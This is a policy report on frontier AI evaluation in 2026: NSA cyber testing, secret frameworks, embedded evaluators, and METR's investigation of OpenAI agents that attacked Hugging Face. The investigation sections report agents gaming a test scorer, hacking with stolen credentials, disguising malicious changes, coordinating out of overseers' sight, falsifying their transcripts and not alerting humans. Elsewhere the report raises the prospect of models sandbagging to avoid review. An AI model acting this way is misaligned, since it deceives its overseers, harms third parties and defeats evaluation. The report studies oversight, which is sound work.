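The process starts with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access partly to help them protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, against attack.

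Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, not before its public release as Forlini describes, so the government could see a model well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that allowed only three would still comply. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that are appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

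The order gives the American centre a small role. Officials must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the NSA makes the key decision. NIST describes the centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations, focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

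*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order's classified benchmarks and review before release as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process as the basis for a mandatory licence or approval, so a developer can release a model without taking part.

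On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration planned to show the details only to participating companies, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, so it is unclear whether the British institute would get early access.

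Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and abuse of power, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent.

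There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, and a hostile government could use a precise account of which hacking abilities worry the NSA. But the government could publish much of the framework, including who decides, how long they have and what happens when they find a problem, without revealing the tests. The White House declined to comment to Axios, and Forlini could not establish whether it was worried about national security or did not want outside experts to comment.

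Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The secrecy makes this weakness harder to correct. The paper suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Involving these centres would add time and cost, but it would provide an independent check without making any test public.

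### What the agreements can and cannot secure

One advantage of agreements is that officials can add a company or change the terms without waiting for a new law, as CAISI did in May 2026. A company may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and to let its engineers answer questions, if it sees the testers as partners and trusts them with its secrets. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. That suggests it finds the centre useful, though a company might also prefer a friendly tester to a regulator that can fine it.

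A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies know the most about AI and can slow their own models down if they think the situation is dire. But in the same conversation the official complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". If so, a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind the others.

The main objection to these agreements is that a company can later offer less time, keep the safeguards on during testing or withdraw. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts to be open were good but depended on their goodwill, which he did not think was enough. The White House Accord of September 2026 has the same limitation because its commitments are voluntary.

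In the United States in 2026, however, most of the known interference with the centre came from the government. The administration removed Burns and, according to Transformer, stopped the centre in June from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Agreements with companies do not protect the centre from such interference, because they do not bind the White House.

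Legislation could help with this second problem. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law. That would make the centre harder to abolish and could give it steadier funding. But establishing the centre in law would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models. Congress would also have to give it a right of access and set a penalty for refusing. Britain's institute has more money and staff, but it also lacks a right of access.

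## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must hack into a program through one particular weakness. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

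OpenAI then voluntarily invited METR to examine how the agents had behaved. As the newsletter Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the incident. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and, in unusual detail, what the investigation required.

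### People, time and computing power

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, or 18 person-days. They did much of the writing and revising elsewhere, and published their 91-page report on August 26, four weeks after agreeing on the terms. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it gave them.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance to cost about that much. At that price, 25 investigations would use up the American testing centre's $10 million budget, leaving nothing for salaries.

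Money alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also limits how fast a customer can use its models. It first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

If the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators received averaged 5 million tokens each, passing all of them through a model once would take 2 hours and 42 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. (The average is an assumption because OpenAI withheld some of the figures on length.) The investigators ran 12 separate searches of the full set, which would have taken more than 32 hours of a two-day visit at the first limit and a little over three hours at the last.

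### Why the investigators gave the reading to AI

Each transcript recorded one agent's full run, including its reasoning and actions. Many were several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, or 50 hours of reading, the whole set would have taken one person 65,000 hours to read, or about 36 working years of 1,800 hours each. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. Besides the transcripts, there were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

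Reading 12 hours a day for all six days, the three investigators together would have finished about four transcripts of a million tokens each, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

For each kind of behaviour that interested them, such as deceiving humans, the investigators told the model to go through every transcript, list the relevant entries, explain each one and rate its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and checked what they could against the transcripts.

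At first, OpenAI's safety filters hindered the investigation because material about hacking tends to trigger them. The company then let the investigators use the model without the filters, and they call this access crucial to their work. An auditor with an ordinary customer's account might have been unable to analyse the same transcripts.

The agents reduced an impossible amount of reading to well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still too much for three investigators to read properly in six days. The investigators ran searches on how the attacking agents organised themselves into teams and avoided security checks, but could make little use of the latest results.

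### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the mistakes were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were real.

Other results depended on how the question was worded. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents in the dataset had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates using looser definitions were around 50%.

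The investigators were more worried by the model's tendency to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, it concluded that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

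Wijk and colleagues therefore suspect that the episodes in their report make the agents look more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. They also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them. They were using it to analyse the evidence, but it was also under investigation because it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it in a deliberate lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

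A model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, although it would probably have been less capable. Investigators could also run the same search with two unrelated models and read the passages where the results differ.

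The writer Robin Sloan raised a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly honest model. He argued that people who have a model read documents for them get answers to the questions they already had, but miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading. The investigation supports this. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators found this only while following up the results, and added a search for it on their last visit.

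The investigators could check some of the AI's work rigorously. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the AI analysts helped build a method for estimating the times. The investigators tested it on about 139,000 actions whose times they already had, hiding each time and comparing it with the estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found the method accurate to within a few minutes. There was no similar test for whether an agent had meant to deceive someone, so the report's times and message counts are more trustworthy than its descriptions of motives.

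Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He thinks misbehaviour by groups of AI agents is getting harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand it. The agents in this incident reasoned in readable language, but future ones may not. The investigators believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but people could not have done the work in six days without AI.

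### The terms

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for release?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

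The last question was worth asking, even though OpenAI requested it and it might seem convenient for the company. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into computer systems, how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, or whether its plans to prevent another one were adequate. It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

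OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. But the company had told a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, has a section on the activity in May.

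The investigators were not asked to find out whether the agents had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face and the targets they hacked on the way there. Two weeks after the report came out, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had identified other sites the agents had reached.

The investigators also could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct experiment, which would have been to give the model a solvable task in the same surroundings and see whether it still cheated. The investigators could only read records of what it had done.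 They had to ask OpenAI for each set of data because they could not search its systems themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and worked with OpenAI on wording to show where it had removed information.

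The investigators also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. This is a useful safeguard because readers who cannot see the missing material at least have the investigators' word on whether it mattered. But OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, which they could not check because they did not see it before publication.

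### How the second and third visits changed the evidence

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of larger files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

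On August 3 the outside investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They were willing to go ahead without it as long as the report described what was missing. OpenAI took that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer, but it invited them back to ask about the data they had and continue their analysis.

During the second visit, the investigators began to work out how much they were missing. If the transcripts were complete, each message on the message board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators took 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them.

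With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for messages the search had missed, it concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. After two visits, the investigators had still not received records of about 70% of that activity.

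OpenAI told the investigators this on August 12 and invited them back to work with a fuller set. It provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found the first, smaller set by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, which could easily miss agents that had played other parts. The new set came from a simple search for every ExploitGym run in the period that had used the main message board. The investigators had proposed a similar method and could understand exactly what it would include.

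When the investigators repeated their test on the new set, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that had produced them and another six to a likely author. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The test could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels, but other searches suggested that those channels carried little of the traffic.

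The investigators learned from the new transcripts that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which they had thought was a stage of some project, was usually the name of an agent. That agent had organised much of the research into cheating. They also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. Greenblatt recalls that they reached a decent understanding of some of these points only on the final day.

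If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a much less accurate report. Nothing suggests that the company chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone, since it was still trying to understand the incident itself. But a regulator that receives records selected by a company should ask for a second, independent record to check them against. The investigators' drafts may also have given OpenAI a reason to provide more, because it knew the published report would otherwise describe the gap.

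### Whether the investigation was independent

Some readers of the report argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, made the first selection of evidence and supplied the analysis model and computing power. It could remove passages before publication, and if it disliked the result, it could decline to invite METR after the next incident.

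Wijk and colleagues partly concede this last point. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages the concerns changed.

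The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. Its staff made time for them during a busy period, it gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and it twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate. They think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. A company that is only criticised for letting investigators in may well not do so again, and at the time no American agency was ready to take their place.

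The report also includes findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. In July the company said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. They also found that over 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in, and that none tried to alert a human.

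On this evidence, OpenAI's terms restricted what the investigators could ask more than they distorted the findings. The report is a fairly reliable account of how the agents behaved during one week, but it provides almost no basis for judging whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A commentary in Fortune (2026) therefore went too far in this case when it argued that the public knew about this and similar incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Hugging Face could also reconstruct about 17,600 actions from its own records, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But only OpenAI had the transcripts, which show why the agents did what they did.

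Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI want a federal body that could investigate AI incidents without the company's consent. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their proposal for an agency that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. The agency would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and the law would protect some confidential information.

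Some officials have since used their existing powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Members of a Senate subcommittee also sent the company letters asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

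A subpoena could cover subjects that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation, such as its safeguards. But if Bonta's office obtained the same transcripts, it would also have 65,000 hours of reading. It would need its own AI analysts and people able to check their work, and OpenAI might not offer it free credits or a higher processing limit.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

In July, before the investigation began, METR had published an account of what investigators need after a serious incident. METR wants companies to systematically record cases of agents misbehaving, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could have a lot of work, because METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

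OpenAI met some of METR's requirements at least in part and others not at all:

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
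| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The missing items could explain why the agents behaved as they did. For example, an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. That training might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from other agents, but the investigators could not look into it under the agreed terms.

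With access to the training data, the investigators could have searched it for earlier cases of agents helping one another to cheat, and checked whether the training had rewarded the agents for it. That would have shown whether the explanation was plausible. To test it properly, somebody would have to train a version of the model without the collaboration exercises and see whether its agents still took orders from one another.

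METR calls this kind of experiment an ablation test. It could cost far more than $400,000 for a large model, because it means repeating at least part of the training. It would also require OpenAI's training data and software, and probably the help of the engineers who built the model. A court or a regulator could order the company to hand over its records, but an ablation test would also need the company's staff and computers.

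## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, usually for weeks or months, with some of the access its employees have. The evaluator can watch a model while the company is still training it. METR's investigators, by contrast, arrived at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face was over and spent six days there.

In September 2026 Apollo Research cited the Hugging Face attack to support its argument that testing only finished models is not enough. Such tests could not have caught the attack, and they do not show whether a company monitors all of its own AI agents. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the attack supports the conclusion, since nearly all the agents involved ran on an internal model.

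### The promises of September 2026

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did.

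On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, also links to statements by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The promises also covered publication. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published on September 22, included time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company broke its own rules.

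### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on September 18, with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the American testing centre's 2026 budget.

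Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although the company said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

On October 15, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues on that team. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

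METR had already been working at Anthropic for two months by then. Its first large assessment there examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

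METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. An outsider testing the public models could not have made that judgment as confidently.

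Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements, each on a different subject, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research has the largest embedded team whose size is known. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

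METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within those limits. This should let METR study how training produces misbehaviour, a subject that OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring systems.

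Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI will cover the cost of compute and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

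Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

### What the companies delivered

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

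If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they prevent an employee from discreetly reporting a problem that managers would rather hide.

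OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilots fall short of the promise, but he welcomes them because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions.

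The open letter of September 18 offers a stricter standard than the companies' own promises. It has five conditions, covering independence, a variety of evaluators, openness, protection from retaliation, and access. The two companies' arrangements meet some of them better than others:

| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and records, depending on the assessor |
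| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | About 15 interviews for the first large assessment | Restricted for Apollo Research |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Works alongside SecureBio and Accenture | Four organisations |
| Full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions only to protect critical interests, such as trade secrets or public safety | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

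The letter also asks for direct communication with the company's board. Transluce partly has this, because it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take complaints there. The letter also asks for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, to protect evaluators from retaliation.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these restrictions. If Transluce found that such a model was prone to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

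### The dispute over publication

Besides seeking control over what embedded evaluators could publish, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that the evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Being watched could make it harder for evaluators to talk frankly with employees.

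The fear of leaks is reasonable, because evaluators may learn how a company trains its models and then take a job elsewhere. Thieves could also target the evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its systems that it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Working on the company's premises, on its own computers, reduces this risk but makes evaluators more dependent on the company.

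Information about how dangerous a model is can also help a competitor build one. To judge how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, METR needed details of the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

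METR's formal rights had improved since an earlier review of another part of the August risk report, when Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from that earlier review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had relied on a single internal document. METR could see much more for the later review, so there was much more that Anthropic could remove.

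Amodei arguably kept his promise to let evaluators publish "key findings", since METR published its conclusions. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who will not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to rely on private auditors because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check private books against accepted rules, but an AI evaluator has to make judgments, and researchers can develop better methods only if they can see the evidence behind those judgments.

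The open letter would allow redactions only if they are limited in time and purpose. Its exceptions include critical intellectual property, so Anthropic could argue that even its extensive redactions complied. So far, evaluators have mainly secured the right to describe the gaps redactions leave. METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's agreement also bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make it harder to mislead readers, but they do not let anyone else check the conclusions.

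### The White House Accord

On September 29 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Anthropic describes the audit layer as a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so either an auditing firm or a testing organisation such as METR would count.

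The signatories had no deadline until December 3, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors could apply, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

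A company that misses the deadline breaks its promise but not the law, because the pact creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the pact's message to the companies as "police yourselves". President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Accord leaves room for federal legislation, and the government could pressure a company in other ways, as it did when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

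The Accord may also be easy to comply with. OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If they do, a company can comply by running a few short projects on subjects it has agreed to.

### How independent the evaluators are

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's, because Anthropic pays Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

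The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks this does not go far enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that many evaluators get money from charities whose wealthy donors also invest in AI companies, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to the groups checking their pollution. The comparison shows why the public might distrust the arrangement, but not that any donor has influenced a finding.

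His more specific criticisms concern AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page standard for outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company now, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

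METR disclosed those job talks in its report, which is why Bak-Coleman could cite them. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but the evaluator still has a reason to please a future employer. Taking that person off the assessment would have avoided this problem. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which suggests that the company sees the same problem.

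Goodfire is assessing OpenAI but has ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire in 2025 and may still hold the shares. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Under its conflict policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself.

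The evaluators' wish to be invited back may matter more than shares, job offers or friendships at the company, because it affects even evaluators who have none of these. METR admitted that this kind of concern had influenced its judgment calls in the Hugging Face investigation. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem. Even if a funder promises to support an evaluator after a critical report, only the company can offer another visit.

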